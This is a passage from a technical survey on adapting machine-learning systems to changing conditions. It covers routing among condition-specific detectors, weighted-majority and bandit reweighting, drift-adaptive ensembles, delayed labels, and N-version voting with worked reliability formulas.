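| Model 1 with its gate | 52.7% | 5.6% | 41.7% |
| Chain of three | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |
| Chain of three, forced to answer | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0% |

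The system gives fewer wrong answers mostly because the first gate can reject images, which requires no specialists. The specialists answer about a third of the images that the first gate rejects, and 83% of those answers are right. When the system must always answer, the chain beats model 1 by only 4.8 points. Even this gain may come partly from size, because the gates are larger networks than the classifiers and Aldomà and colleagues did not test a larger classifier on its own.

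### Switching at a boundary

If a router switches models at 10 lux and the readings at dusk vary between 9 and 11, it may change models every second. Each model misses different objects and draws slightly different boxes, so detections flicker and a tracker that follows objects from frame to frame may lose them. Switching can also take time if the system has to load the new model.

One solution is to use two thresholds, as a thermostat does. The router changes to the night model below 8 lux and back to the day model only above 12. The gap has to be wider than the normal variation in the readings. Between 8 and 12 lux, whichever model was already active stays active, so both models have to work in that range. Training them on images from the boundary helps. *A Study on Data Selection for Object Detection in Various Lighting Conditions* (2024) found that adding a small number of dusk and dawn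 images improved detection both by day and at night. The largest gain, 7.6% in mAP, came from a model otherwise trained only on night images.

The other fix is a minimum dwell time after each switch, during which the router may not switch again. A dwell time of five seconds limits it to 12 switches a minute, however noisy the signal is. But a car at 108 km/h travels 150 metres in five seconds, so a car that has just switched to its day model could be well inside a tunnel before it can switch back. Letting the router switch early when the light changes by a very large amount would avoid this.

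Blending replaces the sudden switch with a gradual one. Near the boundary between conditions, both models run and the system takes a weighted average of their outputs. If the day model gives a 90% probability that an object is a car, the night model gives 50%, and the night model's weight is 0.3, the blended probability is 78%. As the light falls, the night model's weight rises smoothly to 1. Running both models takes more computation than running one. Blending is also harder for detectors, because the system must first match the two models' boxes for each object. A specialist that gives wrong outputs with high confidence outside its own condition still affects the result.

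In *SWITCH*, Marda, Kulkarni and Vaidhyanathan (2024) built a test bed for experiments with switching models at run time. Images arrive in a queue, and the active model processes them in order. A control loop monitors the results, decides whether a change is needed, and writes the name of the new model to a small file. A loader watches this file and switches to that model. All the models are already in memory, which avoids the delay of loading one.

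The SWITCH test bed comes with five sizes of the same detector. Its simplest strategy chooses by workload, using the smallest model when 15 to 30 images arrive per second and the largest when fewer than 2 do. Another strategy, AdaMLS, chooses the model with the highest confidence that still meets a target response time, so it may favour an overconfident model. Researchers can replay real web traffic, such as the logs of the 1998 football World Cup site, and upload their own strategies. But the five detectors were trained on the same data and differ only in speed and accuracy; none specialises in particular weather or light. SWITCH therefore provides the machinery for switching by condition, but no evidence that such switching helps.

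### Mapping where each detector works

The designer of a router that sends foggy images to one detector and dark images to another needs evidence that each detector suits the images it receives. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles*, gradually increase simulated bad weather in an image until the detector fails, then average this first failure point over many images. The resulting average for each kind of weather does not show whether the detector copes with moderate fog and moderate rain together.

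Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) mapped such combinations in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*. They edited 7,481 road images to add fog, darkness, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at nine levels from 0 to 1. In their fog model, the share of light that reaches the camera from an object d metres away is exp(−0.06sd), where s is the fog level. For an object 50 metres away, the share is 22% at level 0.5 and 5% at level 1.

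They scored three detectors on how well they found vehicles, using

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct detections, FP of false ones and FN of missed vehicles. They called a detector adequate if its F1 was at least 0.65.

| Detector | F1, clear images | F1, fog 0.5 and darkness 1 | Settings where adequate (of 4,201) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
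| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

Routing among the three detectors would gain little over using YOLO11s alone, even though their ranking in fog and darkness is the reverse of their ranking in clear images. At 2,626 settings, or 62.5% of the total, some but not all of the detectors are adequate. All three are adequate at no more than 489 settings, because RT-DETR-L is adequate at only 489. At least one is therefore adequate at no more than 3,115 settings. YOLO11s alone is adequate at 3,007, so a perfect router would add at most 108 settings, or 2.6% of the total. These were generic detectors, though, and models trained specially for fog or darkness might complement each other better.

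A full map of three weather factors takes 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 tests per detector. To reduce this number, Li, Cao and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score at untested settings and how uncertain each estimate is. The method then tests the setting that should settle the most doubtful pass-or-fail decisions, updates the estimates and repeats. It stopped after 69 tests on average. In 188 of 190 runs, it wrongly passed at most 5% of the failing settings and wrongly failed at most 5% of the passing ones. It missed one of six failing settings in one of the remaining runs and one of thirteen in the other, so it can still miss a small region of failure.

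Each detector needs its own map. Decisions were wrong 34.5% of the time with another detector's map, compared with 0.95% with the detector's own. The map also depends on the scene. For a new image from a drive already covered by the method, it wrongly passed 22% of the failing conditions, and still passed 16% after four extra tests. It is still unknown whether the maps hold for natural weather on new roads.

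Retraining can also make a routing table out of date. In the experiments by Reda and colleagues, YOLO11-L led RT-DETR-L by 64.9 to 61.7 mAP after ten passes through the road images. After 100 passes, RT-DETR-L led by 79.1 to 76.2. A routing table based on the earlier versions could send images to YOLO11-L even though it is now the weaker detector.

The choice of score also matters. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, drove a car towards a parked sedan and a dummy pedestrian on a test track with artificial rain. They measured the greatest distance at which a detector's output stays above a chosen quality with a chosen probability, and averaged it over many choices of quality and probability. For the sedan at night in the rain, this average distance was 37 metres with the detector GLIP and 22 metres with DyHead, but DyHead had the better F1, 0.53 against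 0.45. A router for emergency braking should probably use GLIP, since early and stable detection matters more there than the average score over all distances.

### One generalist for all conditions

The alternative to routing is to train one large model on every condition. This model needs no router, so inputs can't be misrouted, and nobody has to decide whether rain at dusk belongs to "rain" or "night". Training on one condition can improve the model's performance in another, but it can also make it worse, which researchers call negative transfer. The model is also harder to update. Retraining it to fix errors at night may change its behaviour by day, so engineers have to test it again in every condition.

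*A Study on Data Selection for Object Detection in Various Lighting Conditions* compared detectors trained on the same number of images but with different shares of day and night. The day-only and night-only models were each best in their own condition, while an even mix was best across both. Adding a small amount of data from the condition a model lacked helped a lot. Replacing 10,000 of the night-only model's images with day images improved its daytime performance by 16%, and the opposite change improved the day-only model's performance at night by 10%. More images of a condition did not always help, as a model trained with 50% day images did better by day than one with 70%.

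This comparison favours the specialists because together they used twice as many images as the mixed model, and each trained on twice as many from its own condition. A team with all those images could train a generalist on the whole set, but the study did not test this.

In *OmniLight*, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a unified model, also called OmniLight, on the combined data to remove shadows and uneven or coloured light from photographs. They compared it with separate copies of a model called DINOLight, each trained for one task. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which is higher when the restored image is closer to the correct one.

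| Test set | Specialist (DINOLight) | Unified (OmniLight) |
|---|---|---|
| White light (Ambient6K) | 22.79 | 23.48 |
| Coloured light (CL3AN) | 21.11 | 20.86 |
| Shadows (WSRD+) | 27.17 | 26.90 |

In a 2026 competition with three similar tasks, the specialists scored higher on this measure each time, but by less than 0.15 decibels. On the white-light task, human judges preferred the unified model, OmniLight, by 9.5 points to 8. Oh and colleagues also found signs of negative transfer. OmniLight sometimes added false colours to images with simple shadows, which they suspect it learned to do from the coloured-light data.

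The two approaches are about equal on these results, but OmniLight needs about 74% more computation than one specialist, excluding a pretrained network that both use. OmniLight also contains a learned router that blends the outputs of several small subnetworks according to the image, so the results support training on all the data together more than they support doing without specialisation. Because the task was image restoration, the results may not apply to detecting pedestrians.

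A model trained on a wide range of images still needs training on its operating domain. RT-DETR-L scored 53.0 mAP on the everyday photographs it was built for, but only 34.3 on road images in tests by Reda and colleagues. After 100 training passes through road images, it reached 79.1. YOLO11-L rose from 51.3 to 76.2. These gains of 25 to 45 points are much larger than the 4 points or less from routing, so a team should normally train a generalist on its own conditions before considering a router.

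Routing is easier to justify when different conditions need different sensors, such as a thermal camera in the dark, or when a generalist would run too slowly on the available hardware. To find out whether routing is justified in a particular case, a team would have to compare the specialists with a generalist of similar total size trained on all their data, and test each specialist outside its own condition. None of these experiments did both.

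## Shifting weight between models as the data changes

A router follows rules that engineers wrote or trained in advance, so it needs a signal that identifies the current condition. Often no such signal exists. For example, the tastes of a shop's customers can change without any visible change in the sensor readings or data fields. But if the system later receives feedback on how well its models did, it can give more weight to those that have been right recently, even if nobody knows why they did better.

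The choice of method depends on whether every model can be scored or only the one that was used. An electricity company can run several demand forecasts every hour and score all of them once it has measured the actual demand, so weighted voting suits it. The operator of a website that displays one recommendation learns only whether the visitor clicked on that one, which is a problem suited to bandit algorithms.

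### Halving the weight of a wrong model

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, analysed a simple method for predictions with two possible answers:

1. Give each of the n models a weight of 1.
2. Add up the weights behind each answer and output the answer with the larger total.
3. When the correct answer arrives, halve the weight of every model that was wrong.
4. Repeat from step 2.

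Suppose an old model and a new one have equal weights when conditions change. Over the next few cases, the old model makes three errors and the new one makes one. The old model's weight falls to 0.125 and the new one's to 0.5, so their shares are 20% and 80%.

If the best single model makes m errors, the number of errors M made by the vote satisfies

M ≤ 2.41 (m + log₂ n).

*Learning from Experts* (Charikar, 2013) gives a short proof of the bound. Whenever the vote is wrong, models holding at least half of the total weight were wrong, so halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. After the vote has made M errors, the total weight of the n models is therefore at most n(3/4)^M. The best model, with m errors, still has a weight of (1/2)^m, so the total is at least that. Combining these two limits gives the bound on M. With eight models, the best of which makes 20 errors,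 the vote makes at most 55.

The guarantee holds however the data changes, but it assumes that every model makes a prediction in every case and that the correct answer arrives before the next case. It is also loose. If the best model has a 20% error rate, the guarantee still allows the vote to be wrong nearly half the time. A randomised version does better by following one model, chosen with probability proportional to its weight, and multiplying the weights of wrong models by 3/4. Its expected number of errors is at most 1.15m + 4 ln n, or about 31 in the same example.

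Both bounds compare the system with the model that is best over the whole period, which may be a poor standard if conditions change halfway. Weights from before the change also make the system slow to adapt. Suppose the new model made 15 more errors than the old one before the change, so that its weight is about 33,000 times smaller. If the old model now errs in 40% of cases and the new one in 10%, the new model needs about 50 cases to reach the same weight as the old one.

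Littlestone and Warmuth's remedy is a floor below which no weight can fall. With a floor at 1/64 of the leader's weight, the new model is never more than six errors behind and catches up in about 20 cases. If the data consists of s periods and the best model in period i makes mᵢ errors, the total number of errors is at most a constant times (s log n + Σmᵢ). In *Tracking the Best Expert*, Herbster and Warmuth (1998) proved a related result for losses of at most one per case. The extra loss over an ideal strategy that switches to the best model at every change depends on the number of changes and the ideal strategy's loss, but not on the length of the sequence.

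### Bandits, when only the chosen model gets feedback

A multi-armed bandit algorithm is named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here, each model is a slot machine and the payout might be a click. The algorithm has to keep trying models that currently look worse, because otherwise it cannot detect when one of them becomes the best.

Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms add a bonus to each model's average reward, which is larger for models with less evidence. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed a version by Kocsis and Szepesvári that gradually discounts old evidence:

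1. Use each model once.
2. For each model i, add up γ^(t−s) over all past requests s that it handled, where t is the current request and γ is slightly below 1. This gives a discounted count Nᵢ. Compute the average reward X̄ᵢ with the same weights.
3. Compute the bonus cᵢ = 2B √(ξ ln n / Nᵢ), where n is the sum of all the counts, B is an upper limit on the reward and ξ sets the amount of exploration.
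4. Use the model with the highest X̄ᵢ + cᵢ, record the reward and return to step 2.

With γ = 0.99, a result from 100 requests ago has 37% of the weight of a new one. While a model is idle, its count shrinks and its bonus grows until the algorithm tries it again. Garivier and Moulines also proposed a sliding-window version, which uses only results from the last τ requests.

For the discounted version, they proved a limit on how often the system uses an inferior model during T requests with Υ abrupt changes. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, the limit is

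T(1 − γ) + Υ/(1 − γ).

The first term is the loss from retesting models, and the second is the loss from reacting late to changes. Their sum is smallest when 1 − γ = √(Υ/T). For a million requests and four changes, this gives a memory of roughly 500 requests. The omitted constants can be large, especially when the models perform almost equally well. The analysis assumes independent, bounded rewards whose distributions stay constant between changes. Choosing γ this way also requires an estimate of the number of changes. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) instead sets γ from the total amount of change, which also covers gradual drift.

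Garivier and Moulines also proved that an algorithm whose losses grow only logarithmically in stable conditions must lose at least on the order of T/log T over T rounds when conditions can change. An algorithm that is near-optimal in stable conditions therefore cannot adapt quickly when they change.

### Champions, challengers and shadow models

Many teams prefer to make the switch themselves. In a champion-and-challenger release, the current model (the champion) handles most requests and a new model (the challenger) handles a small random share. If the challenger does better over a long enough period, the team promotes it.

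Measuring a challenger's success rate can take a long time. With 10,000 requests a day, a challenger with a 1% share gets 100 trials a day. If its success rate p is 5%, the standard error after n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n), so reducing the error to half a percentage point takes 1,900 trials, or 19 days. Even then, the measured rate could easily be anywhere between 4% and 6%. If customers' tastes shift every two weeks, they will have changed before the test ends.

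A 10% share would provide the same evidence in about two days, and the trial would lose the same number of successes in total. If the challenger's true success rate is 3% and the champion's is 5%, 1,900 trials of the challenger would produce about 38 fewer successes at either speed. However, the larger share exposes more people before anyone can spot a serious defect.

In shadow running, the new model receives a copy of every request, and the system records its answers without using them, so users aren't affected. In this example, it would collect 1,900 answers in under five hours. But shadow running can measure success only if the right answer becomes known whichever model is in use, as it does with electricity demand. It can't measure the success of recommendations, because users can't click on items the site never displayed. A recommender team can still use a shadow run to find crashes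 and absurd outputs before giving the new model live traffic.

### Ensembles that add and drop members

The methods described so far choose among existing models. If none of them suits the new conditions, the system needs a new one. Three well-known ensembles train new members as labelled data arrives.

Kolter and Maloof (2007), in *Dynamic Weighted Majority*, extended the halving rule. For each new example, their algorithm does the following:

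1. It takes a weighted vote and multiplies the weight of each wrong member by β, typically 0.5.
2. It rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, then removes members below a threshold.
3. If the vote was wrong, it adds an untrained member with a weight of 1.
4. It trains all members on the example.

The algorithm votes and trains on every example, but for noisy data it can wait and adjust the weights and add or remove members only once every p examples. In one test, Kolter and Maloof used 120 examples and changed the classification rule after the 40th and the 80th. By the end of each 40-example period, the ensemble was almost as accurate as a single model restarted exactly when the rule changed, though it took longer to reach that accuracy. On 26 data sets without drift, it performed about as well overall as a single model.

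With their threshold of 0.01, a member disappears once it has made seven more errors than the leader. If its conditions return later, the ensemble has to learn them again. Learn++.NSE, by Elwell and Polikar (2011), in *Incremental Learning of Concept Drift in Nonstationary Environments*, keeps every member. It works on batches:

1. It tests the current ensemble on the new batch. Examples that the ensemble got wrong receive a weight of 1, and the others a weight equal to the ensemble's error rate. It then rescales these weights to add up to 1.
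2. It trains a new member on the batch.
3. It computes each member's weighted error ε on the batch, caps it at 0.5, and converts it to β = ε/(1 − ε).
4. It averages each member's β over past batches and gives the member a vote of ln(1/β).

Over a single batch, a member with a 5% error gets a vote of 2.94, one with a 20% error gets 1.39, and one no better than chance gets zero. A member with a zero vote stays in storage and can regain influence if it becomes accurate again. In earlier experiments on artificial data, Elwell and Polikar found that the method worked best when no members were removed, particularly when conditions recurred.

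The averaging in step 4 is meant to emphasise recent batches, but it does this poorly for old members. With the published settings, it gives almost equal weight to about the latest 85 results of a member that is 100 batches old. That member's vote would therefore recover slowly after a long period in conditions that did not suit it.

An adaptive random forest replaces its decision trees one at a time. As *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* explains, each tree trains on every new example a random number of times, drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6, so the trees differ. *Streaming Active Deep Forest for Evolving Data Stream Classification* (2020) describes two change detectors per tree, one for warnings and one for drift. According to *Forgetful Forests* (2022), the forest responds to a warning by starting a background tree, which trains but does not vote. If the old tree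 gets much worse, the background tree replaces it.

| Ensemble | Adds a member | Drops a member | When old conditions return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic weighted majority | After a wrong vote | When its weight falls below a threshold | Usually has to learn them again |
| Learn++.NSE | After every batch | Never | Old members can regain their votes |
| Adaptive random forest | After a warning about one tree | When the warning becomes a detected drift | Has to grow suitable trees again |

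Keeping old models helps with recurring drift because reweighting a trained model takes far fewer labels than training a new one. Retraining alone did poorly in Dasari's simulations when two classification rules alternated every 1,000 examples. The best retraining policy averaged 60% accuracy, against 53% for a model that was never retrained. Retraining at fixed intervals reached 70% after a single sudden change but only 56% under alternation. In runs where a new model took 520 examples to train and deploy, more than half of each 1,000-example period had passed before the model came into use. A system that had stored a model for each rule could have switched much sooner, although Dasari did not test one.

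### How the ensembles compare with retrained models

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, compared an adaptive random forest with ordinary random forests on 11 real or partly real data streams, including electricity prices, weather and insect sensors. They retrained the ordinary forests every 50 examples on eight streams and every 500 or 5,000 on the other three. The table averages their accuracy figures across the streams.

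| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest trained once, on the first 100 examples | 59.7% |
| Random forest retrained on the latest interval | 76.8% |
| Random forest retrained on all past data | 78.4% |
| Adaptive forest, updated after every example | 79.9% |
| Adaptive forest, updated at the same intervals as the others | 74.5% |

The adaptive forest beat the forest retrained on all past data on six of the 11 streams when it could learn from each label immediately, but on only three when it had to wait as long for labels as the retrained forest did. Much of its lead with immediate labels came from two streams, electricity and forest cover, where successive labels are often the same. Predicting the previous label each time scored 85% and 91% on these streams, well above the retrained forest. Without them, the retrained forest leads by 78.4% to 77.9%, even when the adaptive forest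 gets labels immediately. All methods ran with default settings, so tuning might change the order.

Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that the type of classifier often matters more than whether it reacts to drift. *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (2026) reports that how an ensemble reacts to drift matters more than which type of tree it uses. The findings are compatible because the second comes from simple artificial streams and compares ensembles that all react to drift.

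A newer kind of single model, the tabular foundation model, has also beaten the adaptive random forest. It is a network pretrained on many artificial tables, and it predicts from labelled examples supplied with each input. The system adapts it by replacing old examples with recent ones, leaving the network unchanged. *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these models on nine data streams. The best, TabFM, averaged 86.9% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for the adaptive random forest. TabFM took about 167 milliseconds per prediction on a graphics processor, while the forest took about 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

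Keeping the most recent examples worked as well as more elaborate ways of choosing them, as long as labels arrived immediately. After the first sudden change in one artificial stream, the foundation models recovered quickly, but before the next change, the adaptive forest did not regain even the lowest accuracy level that Verma and colleagues tracked. Most methods performed similarly on streams with gradual drift. For a new system with tabular data and labels that arrive promptly, these results favour a strong single model given fresh data over an ensemble built to react to drift, if the model's computing requirements are acceptable.

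### When the feedback is late, missing or biased

All these methods depend on feedback that describes present conditions. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives examples of late labels: a bank confirms fraud after a dispute, and a doctor confirms a diagnosis after laboratory tests. It cites tests by Parreira and Prati on 11 datasets, in which measured performance fell as the delay grew.

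The damage depends on how fast conditions change. Verma and colleagues tested a foundation model called TabICL, refreshing its examples once per 1,000 predictions instead of after each one. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.8% on a weather stream, but from 90.6% to 71.0% on a smart-meter stream. A delay can even make adaptation counterproductive. If two conditions alternate weekly and labels arrive a week late, the newest feedback always comes from the other condition. The weights then favour the wrong model for most of each week, and a fixed rule based on the calendar would do better.

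*When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) notes that common methods for handling drift assume labels arrive in time for each update. It describes a partial remedy called re-evaluation. While a case waits for its label, labels from later cases update the model, which then revises its prediction for the waiting case. This can help a bank while it is still investigating a payment, but not after it has released the money.

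Some labels never arrive, which *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) treats as an infinite delay. Missing labels do the most harm when the system's own decisions determine which ones are missing. For example, a lender finds out whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. If a challenger model is better at finding reliable borrowers among the rejected applicants, the lender's data will not show it, and collecting more data of the same kind does not remove this bias.

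The lender can approve a few rejected applicants at random to see whether they repay. Suppose it rejects 300 people a month and approves 2% of them, or six, as an audit. If 20% of such borrowers default, the standard error of the estimated default rate after one month's audits is about 16 percentage points. Reducing it to two points takes 400 audits, or more than five years, and the lender bears the losses from the defaults.

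A bandit has to try models that may be worse, which is acceptable for film recommendations but not for safety-critical systems such as emergency braking. Serious errors are also too rare to guide the weights. If a model makes one dangerous error in 10,000 requests and handles 100 requests a day, the first such error takes 100 days on average to appear. The halving rule treats all errors alike, so until then the system may favour that model because it makes fewer harmless errors.

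Shadow running avoids the danger but leaves gaps in the evidence. If a shadow model would have braked earlier than the active one, the recording does not show how the driver behind would have reacted. A safer way to use feedback is to choose only among models that have all passed the same safety tests, and to base the choice on feedback about matters such as comfort or energy use.

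## Voting among redundant models

Reweighting depends on feedback, which arrives too late to correct an error that can injure someone within seconds. In an N-version system, the models vote on each input, so two correct models can outvote an incorrect third without feedback.

The method is older than machine learning. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) described computers with three copies of each module and a two-out-of-three vote among them. Identical copies share their mistakes, so in 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write a program from the same specification. They expected independent teams to make few identical mistakes. The definition from the IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, requires at least three versions and treats the whole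 unit as failed if there is no majority. It lists avionics and process control as the main uses.

### From several outputs to one

An N-version system with learned models works in four steps.

1. Each version receives its input. The versions can be different models that process the same image, one model that processes several images of the same scene, or a mixture.
2. The models run in parallel, without access to each other's outputs.
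3. The voter matches the outputs, which means deciding which of them count as the same answer.
4. The voter applies a rule and either outputs an answer or withholds it.

Running one model on several inputs goes back to *Data Diversity* (Ammann and Knight, 1986), which proposed giving the same software related inputs and voting on the results. The car-park system could run its detector on the original frame, a slightly brighter copy and a slightly shifted one. This requires no second model, but voting can't correct the error if the detector misses a dark car in all three versions.

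Outputs are easy to match when they are classes such as "stop sign". With numbers, the voter needs a tolerance or can take the median. If three models estimate road friction at 0.50, 0.52 and 0.90, the median is 0.52, while the mean is 0.64. Free text is harder to match, since two correct answers may share few words. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (2026) therefore recommends majority votes among language models mainly for tasks with a fixed set of answers. It also proves that if more than half of the models keep giving the same answer under every small variation of an input, the vote will keep giving that answer too, whatever the remaining models do. This guarantees only stability, because the majority may be consistently wrong.

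### Voting on a single label

These are the common rules for classification:

- Majority voting outputs a class if more than half of the models choose it.
- Unanimous voting outputs a class only if all of them choose it.
- Weighted voting gives each model a weight and outputs the class with the largest total weight.
- Soft voting adds up the probabilities that the models assign to each class and outputs the class with the largest sum.
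- Weighted soft voting multiplies each model's probabilities by its weight before adding them.

The rules can disagree. Suppose three models classify a speed-limit sign as follows.

| Model | Weight | Probability of "30" | Probability of "50" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 90% | 10% | 30 |
| B | 0.35 | 40% | 60% | 50 |
| C | 0.25 | 40% | 60% | 50 |

Majority voting outputs 50, and so does weighted voting, by 0.60 to 0.40. Soft voting outputs 30, by 1.7 to 1.3, because B and C score 50 only slightly higher than 30. Weighted soft voting also outputs 30, and unanimous voting withholds the answer. Soft voting gives the better result here if model A's confidence is justified, but if A is overconfident, soft voting lets one wrong model outvote two correct ones.

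A vote may produce no majority. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, give the example of 11 programs and three possible answers, where the correct answer gets five votes and the others get three each, so none has the six needed for a majority. They propose choosing the most common answer and breaking ties at random, a rule now usually called plurality voting. In one of their simulations, five programs with reliabilities between 36% and 82% chose among four answers. Majority voting was right 73.5% of the time, less often than the best program alone, while plurality voting was right 85.1% of the time. *Software reliability through fault-avoidance and fault-tolerance* compared the two rules on 20 independently developed programs and also found plurality voting usually preferable.

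McAllister and colleagues also show that agreement is weak evidence of correctness when few answers are possible. With only two possible answers, all the models that are wrong give the same answer. If there are r possible answers and the errors are independent, adding voters helps only when each is right more than 1/r of the time. Changing conditions can push accuracy below that threshold. If darkness reduces three models to 40% accuracy on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote among them is right only 35% of the time.

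### Voting on detected objects

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, so the voter must first group the boxes that show the same object. It usually groups two boxes if they have the same class and a high enough intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are 100 pixels wide and equally tall, and one is shifted sideways by 30 pixels, their IoU is 70/130, or 0.54. A shift of 40 pixels lowers it to 0.43, below the usual limit of 0.5, so the voter treats the boxes as two objects.

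*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compares three rules for deciding which groups to keep. The affirmative rule keeps every group. The consensus rule keeps a group if at least half of the detectors contributed to it, and the unanimous rule keeps a group only if all of them did. The table applies the rules to three detectors.

| Detected object | Detectors reporting it | Affirmative | Consensus | Unanimous |
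|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 3 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Cyclist | 2 | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Pedestrian | 1 | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Shadow mistaken for a pedestrian | 1 | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |

The affirmative rule misses the fewest objects but keeps every detector's false detections, which could make a car brake for shadows. The unanimous rule produces the fewest false detections but misses the most objects. With two detectors, the consensus rule is identical to the affirmative rule because it requires only half of the detectors to agree.

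### How often a two-out-of-three vote fails

Suppose each of three models is wrong on a share p of inputs and the vote fails when at least two are wrong. If the errors are independent, a particular pair is wrong while the third model is right with probability p²(1 − p). There are three such pairs, and all three models are wrong with probability p³, so the vote fails with probability

F = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

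For p = 5%, this is 0.7125% + 0.0125% = 0.725%, about a seventh of the single model's error rate.

Independence is unrealistic for models trained on similar data, as the next section explains. Let a be the error overlap, the probability that a second model is wrong given that the first is wrong. Both models in a pair are then wrong with probability ap. If the third model also errs with probability a in such cases, all three are wrong with probability a²p, and exactly two are wrong with probability 3(ap − a²p). The total is

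F = 3ap(1 − a) + a²p.

With p = 5% and a = 0.3, the vote fails on 3.15% + 0.45% = 3.6% of inputs. At a = 0.5, it fails on 5%, the same as one model. If the models fail independently, a = p and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

The result depends on several assumptions.

- All models have the same error rate, and all pairs have the same overlap. A version by Wen and Machida allows these to differ.
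- The third model's chance of error is the same whether one or both of the others are wrong. An input that defeats two models is probably hard, so the chance may be higher. If it is 60% in the example instead of 30%, the errors concentrate on fewer inputs and the vote fails on 2.7% of them instead of 3.6%.
- Any two wrong answers count as a failure. With many classes, two wrong models may give different answers, and then a majority voter withholds its output instead of giving a wrong one.
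- All models always answer, and the voter itself never fails.

Between a = 0.5 and a = 1, the formula gives a higher failure rate for the vote than for a single model, peaking at 5.6% when a = 0.75. This follows from the second assumption. If instead all three models fail whenever any two do, F equals ap, which can never exceed p.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) introduces a useful measure, redundancy effectiveness, which is the fraction of the gain expected from independent versions that the vote delivers. In the example with a = 0.3, independence would have lowered the failure rate by 4.275 percentage points, and the vote lowers it by 1.4, so the effectiveness is 33%.

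Voting can still be worthwhile when errors overlap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) took 48 programs written by AI agents and tested each of the 17,296 possible groups of three on a million inputs. The errors were not independent, but the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. Much of this success came from the 27 programs that never failed on their own. Any group with at least two of them could not fail, which accounts for 10,296 groups. Of the other 7,000 groups, 1,548 (22%) also had no failures.

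Both p and a are likely to change when conditions do. If fog raised p from 5% to 10% and a from 0.3 to 0.5, the vote's failure rate would rise from 3.6% to 10%. Diet and colleagues tested an ensemble of five networks, which is a kind of soft voting, and it was still wrong on more than a fifth of the images in simulated heavy rain.

### Why two models can be more reliable than three

When models disagree, the system can wait for the next image, use a default model, keep its last command or trigger a fallback. A two-model system has no majority when its models disagree, so it withholds its output. It gives a wrong answer only if both models are wrong, which happens with probability ap. The table again uses p = 5% and a = 0.3, and assumes that wrong models always give the same answer.

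| Arrangement | Right | Withheld | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 95.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Two models that must agree | 91.5% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
| Three models, majority | 96.4% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Three models, unanimous | 89.05% | 10.5% | 0.45% |

Two models are more reliable than a majority vote of three if reliability means the absence of wrong outputs (98.5% versus 96.4%), but less reliable than even a single model if it means the share of right answers. The third model turns many disagreements into answers, most of them right, but it also creates new ways for two models to be wrong together.

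Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, also calculated a higher reliability for two models (96.7%) than for three (95.3%), in their case for traffic-sign classifiers that sometimes become corrupted and are regularly restarted. They attribute the difference to withheld outputs and note that the advantage disappears where withholding is unsafe. Real systems therefore usually limit how many outputs in a row the voter may withhold.

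Their calculations contain an error that favours three models. Because of a misplaced bracket, one formula gives three healthy classifiers a failure rate of 1.1%. With the measured values, p = 6.3% and a = 0.37, the correct formula gives 5.3%. Correcting the error would widen the two-model system's lead and make the three-model vote worse than the best classifier alone, which was wrong on 4.0% of images. The comparison with the best classifier is approximate because of the formula's assumptions.

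### When extra cameras lower accuracy

To judge a set of detectors before choosing a voting rule, Nagao and Machida define two measures. Coverage is the share of objects on which at least one detector is right, and certainty is the share on which all of them are. In their example, an image contains a person whom both detectors find, a bicycle that one finds, and a dog that neither finds. Coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. False detections count as errors too. The full formulas are

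coverage = 1 − average of (errors common to all detectors / all objects)

certainty = 1 − average of (errors by any detector / all objects),

where "all objects" includes the false detections and the average is over images. Coverage is what a perfect voter could achieve, one that always picked the detector that was right. Certainty is the minimum for a voter that never discards a unanimous answer.

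Nagao and Machida tested N-version detection on 2,000 images per camera from the driving simulator CARLA. In one experiment, the detector YOLOv8n processed images from up to five cameras mounted side by side, 0.3 metres apart. In another, up to five different detectors processed the images from the centre camera. The table gives coverage and mAP, the detection score from 0 to 100, under the consensus rule.

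| Versions | Coverage, cameras | mAP, cameras | Coverage, detectors | mAP, detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 52.2 | 80.6% | 52.2 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 43.6 | 90.4% | 58.0 |
| 3 | 86.7% | 40.2 | 93.2% | 56.0 |
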